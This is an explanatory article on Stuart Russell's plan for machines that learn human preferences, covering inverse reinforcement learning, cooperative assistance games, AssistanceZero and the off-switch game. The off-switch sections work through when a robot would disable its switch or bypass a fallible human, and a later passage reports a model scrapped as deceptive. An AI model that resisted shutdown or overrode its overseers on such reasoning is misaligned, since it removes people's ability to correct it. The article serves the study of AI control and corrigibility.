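# Stuart Russell's plan for machines that learn human preferences: inverse reinforcement learning, cooperative games and the off switch

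## What does Russell propose, and how did he come to it?

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a standard textbook on artificial intelligence with Peter Norvig. For more than a decade he has argued that people should stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives. He proposes instead to build machines that work for whatever people want, start out uncertain what that is, and learn about it mainly from what people do.

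Russell's proposal concerns what people prefer, which need have nothing to do with morals, and it does not promise that watching people will be enough to learn their preferences. It also includes a rule about whose benefit the machine serves and an account of how it should behave while it still does not know what people want. Popular accounts tend to omit these parts and reduce the proposal to the broader claim that a machine can learn people's values by watching them.

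### Inferring a goal from a record of behavior

The oldest part of the plan is a technique called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In a simple example, a commuter can cycle to work or take the bus, which is ten minutes slower. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how good it is for someone. Hers might subtract one point for every minute of travel and twenty for arriving soaked. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. Hers is to cycle on dry days and take the bus when it rains. That policy is right for those points, because on a wet day she loses ten extra points for the slower bus but would lose twenty for getting soaked on the bicycle. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and searches for a good policy, whereas in IRL an observer uses a record of her mornings to infer the reward function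 she seems to be pursuing.

The record leaves her preferences uncertain. She evidently minds a soaking more than a ten-minute delay, but she would make the same choices whether the penalty for a soaking was eleven points or five hundred. She might also make them because she fears slippery roads.

Russell posed the problem in a 1998 conference paper. People and animals have no visible reward function, so anyone who studies them has to reconstruct one. A machine that learns a task from a demonstrator may also do better if it first works out what the demonstrator wants, as a summary on the web forum LessWrong explains. These reasons had little to do with dangerous machines. Two years later, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and derived three algorithms for finding one. The commuter's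 problem is an example of why there is a set, since several reward functions can explain the same behavior. A reward function that gives every situation the same number belongs to the set for any policy, because then nothing the agent does is better than anything else. Two of the three algorithms also assume that the observer already knows the entire policy, which is never true of someone watching a real person.

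Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, got round the ambiguity by asking for less. Their example was highway driving. They could drive, they wrote, but did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well; the true one might be "personal happiness", which is easy to say and hard to turn into numbers. So they assumed that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a collision or a place in the middle lane, with weights w that the learner cannot see. Let μ(π) be the list of how much of each feature a policy π collects over time, with later moments counting for less. The value of the policy is then w · μ(π). If the learner's policy collects nearly the same features as the driver's, the two score nearly the same, whatever the weights are:

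|w · μ(learner) − w · μ(driver)| ≤ ‖μ(learner) − μ(driver)‖ ≤ ε, for every w of length at most 1.

The algorithm begins with a random policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the driver beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the set. It stops when the margin is ε or less. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features, and that a similar growth in the number of demonstrations is enough. If the features leave out something the driver cares about, the learner's performance falls short in proportion to what is missing.

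However, the weights from the last round may differ from the driver's. The researchers write that the algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly", so a machine can match a person's performance without having learned what the person wants. This hardly matters for a car that has to drive as well as its teacher on the kind of road where the teacher drove. But it matters a good deal for a machine that is to act on someone's behalf in circumstances no one has demonstrated, because the guarantee compares learner and driver only within the same environment.

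### The objection to fixed objectives

The first edition of Russell's textbook, published in the mid-1990s, closed with a chapter on what would happen if AI research succeeded. He told Handelsblatt (2026), a German newspaper, that success then seemed very far off and he assumed researchers would find safeguards along the way. He changed his mind during a sabbatical in Paris from 2012 to 2014. He still saw no real roadmap to machines that equal people in every respect, but he could see that one might take shape. He says the central idea came to him one evening in Paris, as he listened to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on his way to a choir rehearsal. The idea was that the purpose of AI is the overall quality of human experience, which no designer could fully specify as a machine's objective.

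In the usual way of building AI, which Russell calls the standard model, people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. Russell (2022) points out in *If We Succeed* that this covers both a route planner that minimizes a cost function and a reinforcement learning system that maximizes a reward, and that control theorists, statisticians and economists work in much the same way. The model does no harm in chess, because the objective is complete. Outside such artificial settings, people almost always leave something out of the objective, and a capable machine pursues what they wrote down. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and his food and his daughter turned to gold too. In an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, a designer rewards a vacuum robot each time it cleans up dirt, so the robot's best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again.

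Greater ability makes such errors worse. A machine with almost any objective has reason to stay in operation and to acquire resources, because both improve its odds of success. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of slides from January 2017, Russell wrote, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A machine told to fetch coffee therefore has a motive to disable its off switch, even if nobody programmed it to want to survive.

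These arguments against the standard model rest on the structure of the problem and don't depend on Russell's real-world example, which is less secure. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he claims that social media algorithms, which optimize for clicks, learn to change their users so that they click more predictably. His source is a magazine article he co-wrote, and he says only that the effect may be adding to polarization.

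Russell thinks the field went wrong by applying a sound definition of human intelligence to machines. People are intelligent to the extent that their actions achieve their objectives, and they are entitled to have objectives. A machine is not entitled to objectives of its own, so its actions should serve ours. Because those objectives are in people and not in the machine, the machine will be uncertain about them.

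### The three principles

Russell founded a research center at Berkeley in 2016 (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). The purpose of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to slides from January 2017, is to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems". Around the same time, he and three colleagues, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, expressed the idea mathematically. In their cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game (CIRL, 2016), a human and a robot share the human's reward function, but only the human knows it at the start. They used their off-switch game (2017) to study when such a robot would let a person turn it off. Russell then set out the plan for general readers as three principles in *Human Compatible* (2019).

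The first is: "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." The word "only" rules out any interests of the machine's own. Russell compares the arrangement to that between an employer and an employee, but notes that the employee has a life to lead and the robot does not. Rohin Shah, who summarized the book and the papers behind it for his *Alignment Newsletter*, uses the example of coffee. The shared reward can be higher when the human drinks coffee without being higher when the robot does. A robot that had copied the human's goal would want the coffee for itself.

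Russell uses "preferences" in a very wide sense. In the 2022 essay they are preferences "among lotteries over complete futures", meaning a person's ranking of gambles in which each prize is an entire course of events from now on. In a passage of the book that Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell explains that he avoids the word "values" because readers hear morality in it, whereas he means the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise". He also says there that putting values into a machine is exactly the mistake he wants to avoid. He proposes that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer, with billions of different models if necessary. The common question of whose values he intends to install therefore does not apply to his proposal. What the machine should do when people's preferences conflict is a harder question, which he lists as open.

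The second principle is "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." Uncertainty alone does not change how the machine behaves. If a machine does not know whether its owner likes a window seat or an aisle seat and cannot find out, it should weigh the two possibilities by their probability and choose the better seat on average, just as a machine with a fixed objective would. If it can get more evidence, it may do better to ask or watch before acting, and sometimes to let a person overrule its plan. For Russell, therefore, the break with the standard model is that information about preferences flows from people to the machine while it is running.

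The third principle is that the "ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." In slides from January 2017, Russell had called behavior the "best source" of information about human "values", which implies that it is better evidence than other sources. "Ultimate" means instead that the other sources derive from behavior. A machine may read laws, novels or medical records, but people wrote them, and writing is a behavior. The later wording leaves open how good the evidence is, so the principle can hold even if behavior misleads or a machine never finds out what someone wants.

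Russell also defines "behavior" broadly. In the 2022 essay, he includes choices and inaction, commands, requests and permissions, and even artifacts and social structures. This answers the complaint that a machine would have to guess what people could simply tell it, but it also means the principle now excludes almost nothing. What a machine learns from a request, or from a person's failure to object, depends on its human model, meaning its assumption about how a person's wants turn into actions, and the third principle doesn't specify one. Shah thought a completely correct model would be extremely hard to build. He added that a machine that stays uncertain might let people correct its mistakes as they come up, but it was not obvious to him that this would be enough.

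Russell wrote the principles for the people who design AI systems. They describe the problem a well-designed machine should be solving. They are not commands for a machine to look up, and a programmer could not type them in.

### What "provably beneficial" means

In the 2017 slides, Russell proposes defining a formal problem, assuming that the robot solves it arbitrarily well, and proving that the human is better off with the robot than without it. Researchers would then gradually make the assumptions more realistic. Any such proof is about a model, so it applies to actual people only as far as the model fits them.

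In his later essays, Russell reports a theorem a little weaker than the one he wanted. A robot that solves an assistance game, his later and broader term for CIRL-type games, has non-negative value to humans, so it leaves them no worse off. This holds only under assumptions about the robot's initial beliefs, including which reward functions those beliefs allow for.

In a July 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell still asked for formal mathematical guarantees and for systems that are safe by construction, rather than made safe after they are built. He conceded that "safe" is too general a property for a regulator to define, so for regulation he proposed the more modest requirement that developers prove their systems will not cross certain red lines, such as copying themselves without permission or advising terrorists on biological weapons.

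### Language models, 2024 to 2026

Language models came to dominate the field without following Russell's plan. His original complaint does not quite fit them either, because no one writes down a fixed objective for a language model. In the 2024 talk, Russell argued that this had made matters worse. Developers train these models to imitate people, people act on goals, and the simplest way to imitate them, he reasoned, is to have similar goals. The model would then pursue those goals for itself. As evidence, he cited chatbots that had tried to persuade users to marry them, a normal goal for a human but a "deviant" one for a machine.

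If he is right, such a model has learned human goals from human behavior but has broken the first principle by pursuing those goals for itself, like a robot that wants the coffee for itself. The evidence is thin, though, because a system with no goals would also propose marriage if it merely continued a romantic conversation in a likely way. Russell said assistance games would deal with "at least the first problem", that of a wrong objective, and he reported progress in the video game Minecraft. But he said the field was still "some distance away" from telling people to throw out ChatGPT and use an assistance-game system instead.

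Shah had seen a related gap in the book in 2019. Russell expected powerful AI to need several conceptual breakthroughs, while Shah could imagine it coming from learning alone, and a learned system may end up with goals that its training objective did not specify. Russell still held his view in January 2026, when he told Handelsblatt that language models were running into limits and that even the newer reasoning models would probably not suffice without different ideas. His gut feeling was a 25 percent chance that the breakthroughs would come before the investment bubble burst. He said that he and his colleagues had first answers and a theoretical framework for AI that provably benefits people, but he warned that if the breakthroughs did come, the world would have systems more powerful than humans and no solution for controlling them.

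In October 2026 the American technology publication The Information ran an interview with Russell under a headline that sounds like a retreat, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. OpenAI had just scrapped the model it meant to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways, and Russell commented, "I think it's about time". The Ukrainian news site InternetUA gave a fuller account of the interview in translation, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) (roughly, "Fully aligning AI with human interests is impossible"). By that account, Russell said he had first used the term "alignment" of goals in 2014 and now regretted it, because it leads people to think that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what we want. He said that such a machine is out of reach, and that it is a mistake to treat alignment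 as a job to finish before leaving the system to run by itself. He had written much the same in 2019, when he argued that because it is difficult to get preferences exactly right, we should build machines that allow for being wrong about them.

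## How does a robot learn a person's goal by working with them, and has it been built?

Inverse reinforcement learning suggests a simple design for a helpful robot, which watches a person, infers her reward function and then acts on it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found two flaws in this design. One is that a robot acting on a coffee drinker's reward function would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot an objective like Russell's first principle.

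The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching. But making coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A person who wanted the robot to take over would show it where to find the spare coffee and explain what to do when the pot has stood too long on the hot plate. The robot might ask about the button with the steam symbol, or try making a cup and get it wrong. Plain IRL allows none of this, because the robot only observes and the person ignores the robot.

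### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore replaced the observer and the observed with two players on the same team, a human H and a robot R. A CIRL game consists of:

- S, the possible states of the world, which both players can see
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions
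- Θ, the possible reward parameters, of which one, θ, is the true one; it stays fixed throughout the game and only the human sees it
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players
- P₀(s, θ), the prior, meaning the starting probabilities of states and reward parameters, which both players know
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

At each step, both players see the state, act, and then see what the other did. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total of the discounted rewards, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, a_H, a_R; θ)]. The human's policy can depend on θ, but the robot's can depend only on the history of states and actions, so the robot effectively acts without seeing the rewards.

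Because the human and the robot share a reward, both benefit when the robot learns more about θ and chooses better actions. This gives the human a reason to spend some effort revealing θ and the robot a reason to pay attention or ask, although the definition doesn't instruct either of them to do so. Only the robot's ignorance of θ can make the two players disagree about what to do. The model assumes that engineers can build a robot with this objective.

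### Paperclips and staples

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. At the start, the robot treats every value of θ as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples, which are worth 0.51 each to her. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot that expects expert behavior then learns that θ is below 0.5. Since it will get no more evidence, it does best to act on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and make 90 staples. They are worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to her, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on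 her own turn, but the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each. The total is 1 + 50 = 51.

For any θ, making two staples leads to a total value of 92(1 − θ), making two paperclips leads to 92θ, and making one of each leads to 51. One of each is therefore best when neither 92(1 − θ) nor 92θ exceeds 51, so θ must lie between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554. An expert would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. The robot's replies are still the right ones after the human changes her policy, so neither player gains by changing again.

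This proves that expert behavior is not always the human's best reply to a robot that expects it. The benefit of departing from expert behavior is small in this case, though. If every θ is equally likely, departing helps about 11 percent of the time and raises the average total from 69 to about 69.3.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried a larger problem, in which a human steers a robot around a grid for half of the available time and the robot then starts from a random square and steers itself. The reward of each square depended on 3 or 10 features, and the researchers drew 500 sets of reward parameters at random. Both kinds of human were programs. The expert program went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned where that square was and little else. The teaching program chose the path τ that maximizes

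φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) lists how much of each feature the path collects, φ_θ lists how much the robot would expect to see from someone with parameters θ, and η sets how much reward to give up for a more informative path. In the case the researchers illustrate, it visited both areas of high reward. The robot used the same IRL algorithm each time, yet it lost less reward and inferred a more accurate reward function after the teaching demonstrations, with 3 features and with 10. The teaching program had an advantage that people lack, because it knew how the robot learned.

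### Finding the best pair of policies

Problems in which several players hold different information are among the hardest in planning, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a CIRL game can be turned into a problem with a single decision-maker, known as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The decision-maker is a coordinator who cannot see θ. At each step the coordinator picks an action for the robot and a rule for the human, such as "make soup ingredients if you want soup, otherwise wait". In the general case, the hidden state must include everything each player has privately observed, and this grows very fast. In a CIRL game θ is the only private information, so the coordinator's problem has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of a world state and a reward parameter. The robot can therefore play optimally by tracking the current state and a probability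 for each possible θ, without remembering how it arrived at them.

The proof assumes that the two players can settle on their policies before the human learns θ. The researchers call this "clearly infeasible in reality".

The reduced problem is still large, because the coordinator must consider every rule the human could use to choose an action based on θ. If she has three actions and there are six possible values of θ, there are 3⁶ = 729 rules. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to avoid this search. Because the human knows θ and the robot's planned response to each of her actions is available to the solver, the solver can compute her best action for each θ directly. It then has to search only over the robot's actions. In a cooking game with three possible recipes, this cut the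 time for an exact solution from 394 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the game with six recipes in a third of a second.

The faster method also works when the human is noisily rational, meaning that she usually picks the better option but errs more often when little is at stake. It can solve games large enough to produce interesting behavior. In one game, the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the robot starts by preparing meat, which both recipes need. She then adds tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but it lets the robot infer that she doesn't want soup, since she would otherwise have added tomatoes. Pairs that played this way always made the right dish, whereas pairs that used plain IRL failed up to half the time.

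These gains depend on the human's willingness to teach. When simulated humans taught the robot, even imperfectly, the pair made the right dish more than 90 percent of the time. When the simulated humans acted as if they were alone, the figure was about 70 percent, or about 40 percent if they also made errors. Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot study to see whether real people teach, and describe the results as encouraging but very preliminary.

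A robot that does not expect to be taught can leave a person with no way of getting what she wants, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. In their example, one block stands on another, and the human and the robot will each add one more. She wants both new blocks at the side. The robot starts with a 20 percent probability that she wants this and an 80 percent probability that she wants one at the side and one on top. If she puts her block at the side, the robot reasons that a person working alone would always do so if she wanted both there, and half the time if she wanted one in each place. Its probability for the shape she wants rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one third, so it puts its own block on top. If she puts her block on top, the robot puts its block at the side. She gets the wrong shape either way, and the same happens whenever the robot's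 starting probability for the right shape is below one third. A robot that expects to be taught would reason that someone who wanted a block on top would have put it there herself, so a block at the side must mean she wants both there. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one action is enough to reveal the goal in any game where each goal has its own telltale action and the human loses nothing by choosing it.

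If the players cannot agree on such a convention beforehand, they may be able to learn one by playing. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who learn separately over many rounds. Over time, its algorithms guarantee an average reward of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. This is an advance on the coordination problem, but it depends on two conditions that are hard to meet outside the model. The assistant sees the reward after each round, which a CIRL robot does not, and the human also has to follow a prescribed algorithm.

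### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved only very small assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In it, a human and an assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the human sees the plan, so the assistant has to work it out from what she builds and tears down. Each block that either player correctly places or removes earns the pair one point, and each mistake loses them one.

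PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, an assistant that knows nothing about the house mostly places blocks in the wrong spots, so PPO learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues got slightly better results by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and adding a bonus for correct ones, but they warn that such an assistant might earn more reward by keeping the human from building.

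Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero is given the rules and scoring of a game, but the assistant isn't given the house the human wants or the human's next action, so a neural network estimates both from the history of play. The network gives a probability for each type of block at each grid position in the finished house, and for each action the human could take next. The search then tries out sequences of the assistant's actions, draws the human's replies from the predictions, and scores the results by averaging over the houses still possible.

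Such an assistant needs a simulated human to practice with during training, and the researchers compared eight. Some were reinforcement learning programs that built as efficiently as possible. Others imitated 18 recorded sessions by five people, and a third kind combined imitation with planning. The table compares four of the eight with real players.

| Simulated human | Error in predicting real players' actions | House complete after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
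|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward-seeking (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real players | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-seeking programs predicted people badly and built far too fast. Assistants trained with them were the least helpful to other simulated humans. Pure imitation predicted single actions well, but its small errors added up over a session. Imitation with planning came close to people both in single actions and over whole sessions, and it produced the best assistants, so Laidlaw and colleagues used it from then on. The assistant's knowledge of how people build therefore came partly from data on real people, and the theory of the game could not have supplied it.

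In simulation, the human needed 245 actions to build a house alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built about a quarter of the house. An assistant trained to imitate first simulated builders and then a human expert helping others reduced the number only to 241. Sixteen people then each built a house alone and with each of three assistants, in random order. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 and a human expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that when a player corrected AssistanceZero by breaking one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others.

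This is good evidence that a sizeable assistance game can be solved and that the result helps real people, but weaker evidence that the method can learn what people want in general. The players were following a blueprint, so their goal was complete and unchanging, and success was the number of blocks that matched it. The network also learned to predict houses from training games in which the correct house was on record, and no such record exists of what people want from their lives. The imitation-trained assistant was a fairly weak comparison, since it learned from only about nine sessions of expert help.

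### The comparison with human feedback

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce answers that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. They argue that raters can be fooled, so RLHF may reward an answer that only looks good. They also argue that because raters usually judge one answer at a time, a model gains little by asking what the user meant, even if the question would lead to a better answer later. In an assistance game, the reward depends on θ, not on anyone's opinion of the assistant, so the assistant gains nothing by deceiving the human. The reward also covers the whole interaction, so the assistant benefits from asking a question that leads to better help later.

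Their experiment does not test this argument, because they did not train an assistant with full RLHF. They explain that this training would be hard to apply in Minecraft, where more than half of an assistant's actions are movements and a rater could hardly tell whether a step left was better than a step up.

The argument also depends on the reward tracking θ, which it does in Minecraft because the experimenters chose the house. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that one model could play a user with a written task, while another reads the task and judges whether the assistant completed it. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score, but it could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, much as a model trained with RLHF can exploit the raters' mistakes. The proposal for programming is more robust because the reward would come from tests that the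 user cannot see. But the tests are still a fixed objective that someone wrote down, and they can leave things out.

### Language models since 2025

CIRL assumes a fixed θ from a known set, but in conversation people change and refine their requests. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, give the example of a shopper who asks for cake ingredients, then specifies a vanilla cake for twelve, then rules out dairy. They replaced θ with a changing set of goals in plain English, which a language model proposes, ranks and discards as the conversation goes on. In shopping, household and coding tasks with simulated users, at least one version of their system did as well as or better than models that worked from the conversation alone, at a somewhat higher cost. In a side experiment with multiple-choice questions, their ranking method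 found the right answer every time it was among the candidates, while simply asking the model succeeded about 60 percent of the time. When the model had to propose the candidates itself, every method was right only about a third of the time.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses an assistance game to decide when a language model should ask a question. The system simulates the answers a user might give, estimates how much better it could do the task knowing the answer, and subtracts a penalty for bothering the user. It asks only if the result is better than acting at once, so it never asks a question whose answer would change nothing. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences when its prompt included examples of other users.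 A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. The system asked less when users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards. A small reasoning model without this method asked very few questions when set to reason at length.

This method needs no training, so it does not implement the recipe of Laidlaw and colleagues. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) comes closer, because its language model learns to ask questions by practicing on a simulated user who knows the hidden intent.

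Some of the researchers who developed assistance games, including Anca Dragan, have also tried building assistants that don't infer a reward. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers, Dragan and colleagues (2025) argue that assistants that pursue an inferred reward often finish tasks on their own when they should leave important decisions to the person. They trained a coding assistant to increase the user's ability to make whatever changes she wants. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong conventional assistant 78 percent of the time. It made 38 percent fewer suggestions, and participants accepted a larger share of them.

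## Why would such a machine let itself be switched off, and when would it not?

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". This could fail if a machine, like the coffee-fetching robot, has a motive to disable its off switch. Some critics replied that no machine would resist unless somebody had programmed it to preserve itself. In their 2016 preprint *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues turned the dispute into a small game they could solve. They found that a robot has a reason to leave its switch alone if it works for a human, is unsure what she wants, and expects her use of the switch to reflect what she wants.

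### The game and its theorem

The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human, where U may be negative. It can do one of three things:

- act at once, by disabling the switch or otherwise bypassing her, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- tell her its plan and wait, after which she either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0

The robot tries to get as much as it can for her, but it has only probabilities for U. A rational human lets it act whenever U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Waiting therefore keeps the good outcomes and removes the bad ones. Let Δ be the value of waiting minus the value of the robot's best alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human

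Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) } ≥ 0.

The first term is the expected benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off. The second is the expected harm she would prevent if it waited instead of acting. Neither can be negative, and both are positive whenever the robot thinks the action could help but could also hurt. The robot then strictly prefers to wait, even if it is very confident that the action is good.

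The theorem resembles a standard result about free information. Someone who can learn a fact for free before choosing never expects to do worse by learning it, because she can still make the choice she would have made anyway. In the game, the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive or negative.

This works only because her decision depends on U. If the machine were switched off at random, waiting would yield a weighted average of U and 0, which is never more than the larger of the two. Earlier attempts to add an off switch to a machine with a fixed utility function had at best made the machine indifferent to the switch.

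### How deference fades

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once yields 7 − 6 = 1 on average, and switching off yields 0. Waiting for a rational human yields 7 on average, because she switches the machine off only when the action would do harm.

Now suppose she judges correctly only with probability p, which is the same for good and bad actions. Waiting then yields 7p − 6(1 − p) = 13p − 6. This is at least as good as acting if p is at least 7/13, or about 54 percent.

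If the chance of harm falls to 0.01, acting now yields 9.7 and waiting for a rational human yields 9.9. The theorem still holds, but the advantage of waiting shrinks from 6 to 0.2. If the human is fallible and right with probability p, waiting yields 10.1p − 0.2, which exceeds the 9.7 from acting now only if she is right more than about 98 percent of the time. A robot with these beliefs would therefore bypass a human who was right 95 percent of the time.

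The size of the possible harm matters as well as its probability. If the robot faced the same 1 percent risk but stood to lose 500 instead of 20, it would wait for anyone who was right about two times in three. The robot defers less as it comes to expect less harm from acting, even if that expectation is wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general condition for a noisily rational human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. She lets the robot act with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. The robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². It prefers to wait exactly when

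σ² · E[π′(U)] > |μ| · P(C).

Here π′(U) is the rate at which her willingness to let the robot act rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done on its own. The left side combines the robot's uncertainty with how closely her decisions follow her interests. The right side is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks, but an error-prone human still overrules it occasionally. If the robot is certain of U, it will wait for her decision only if she never errs.

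Later work reached similar conclusions with fewer assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that a robot will defer to an imperfectly rational human only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty is not always enough.

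Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants cannot tell which actions are worth proposing. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the resulting loss grew with the number of actions the robot had to choose from.

### Should it obey someone who makes mistakes?

Sometimes a robot should not defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, studied a robot that receives an order at every step, infers what the human wants from the orders so far, and decides whether to comply. They proved that if its model of her is correct, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and that it obeys every order only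 if she is perfectly rational. In the long run, it follows her orders only when they are right. The more mistakes she makes, the more it eventually gains by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

The advantage can disappear if the robot's model of the human's preferences is wrong. In simulations, robots whose models lacked some of the features the human cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. They also suggest a trial period, ten orders long in their experiment, in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain each one individually. If the model often fails to do so, it is probably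 missing something, and the robot should keep obeying.

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a robot that decides when to trust the human brings back the problem the game was meant to solve. He adapts an example from *Human Compatible* in which an assistant may book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. The assistant thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. On average, booking without asking yields 40, and asking yields 40.5 if her answer is reliable. If more than about 1.2 percent of her answers are misleading, the assistant does better to book without asking. An answer might be misleading because the assistant mishears her, she is lying, or she is deceiving herself.

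Neth argues that even when Alice is more likely than the assistant to be mistaken, the assistant can reasonably trust itself only if its initial beliefs about her preferences are reasonable. Specifying those beliefs correctly is presumably as hard as specifying the right reward function, which designers were supposed to avoid by making the assistant uncertain about her preferences.

He also points out that the comparison with free information is imperfect, because a robot that defers gives up the choice that someone receiving information would keep. This difference doesn't matter if the human is perfectly rational. But if 2 percent of Alice's answers are misleading, an assistant that could hear her answer and still decide for itself would book the hotel whatever she said.

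Even the result about free information has conditions that a real machine may not meet. It assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, as many people do, can have good reason to refuse information that might mislead it. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so a realistic machine should allow that it might update wrongly. Neth concludes that any guarantee requires strong assumptions, so it may not apply to real machines.

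His argument shows that robots aren't guaranteed to defer, but not how often they would defer in practice. He accepts that they might do so most of the time, but answers that a single failure could be irreversible. His example, also from Russell's book, is a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A robot that took this risk seriously would have a strong incentive to ask first, as the earlier example of a 1 percent chance of losing 500 showed, so the danger comes from a robot that underestimates the risk.

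### When the robot's assumptions are wrong

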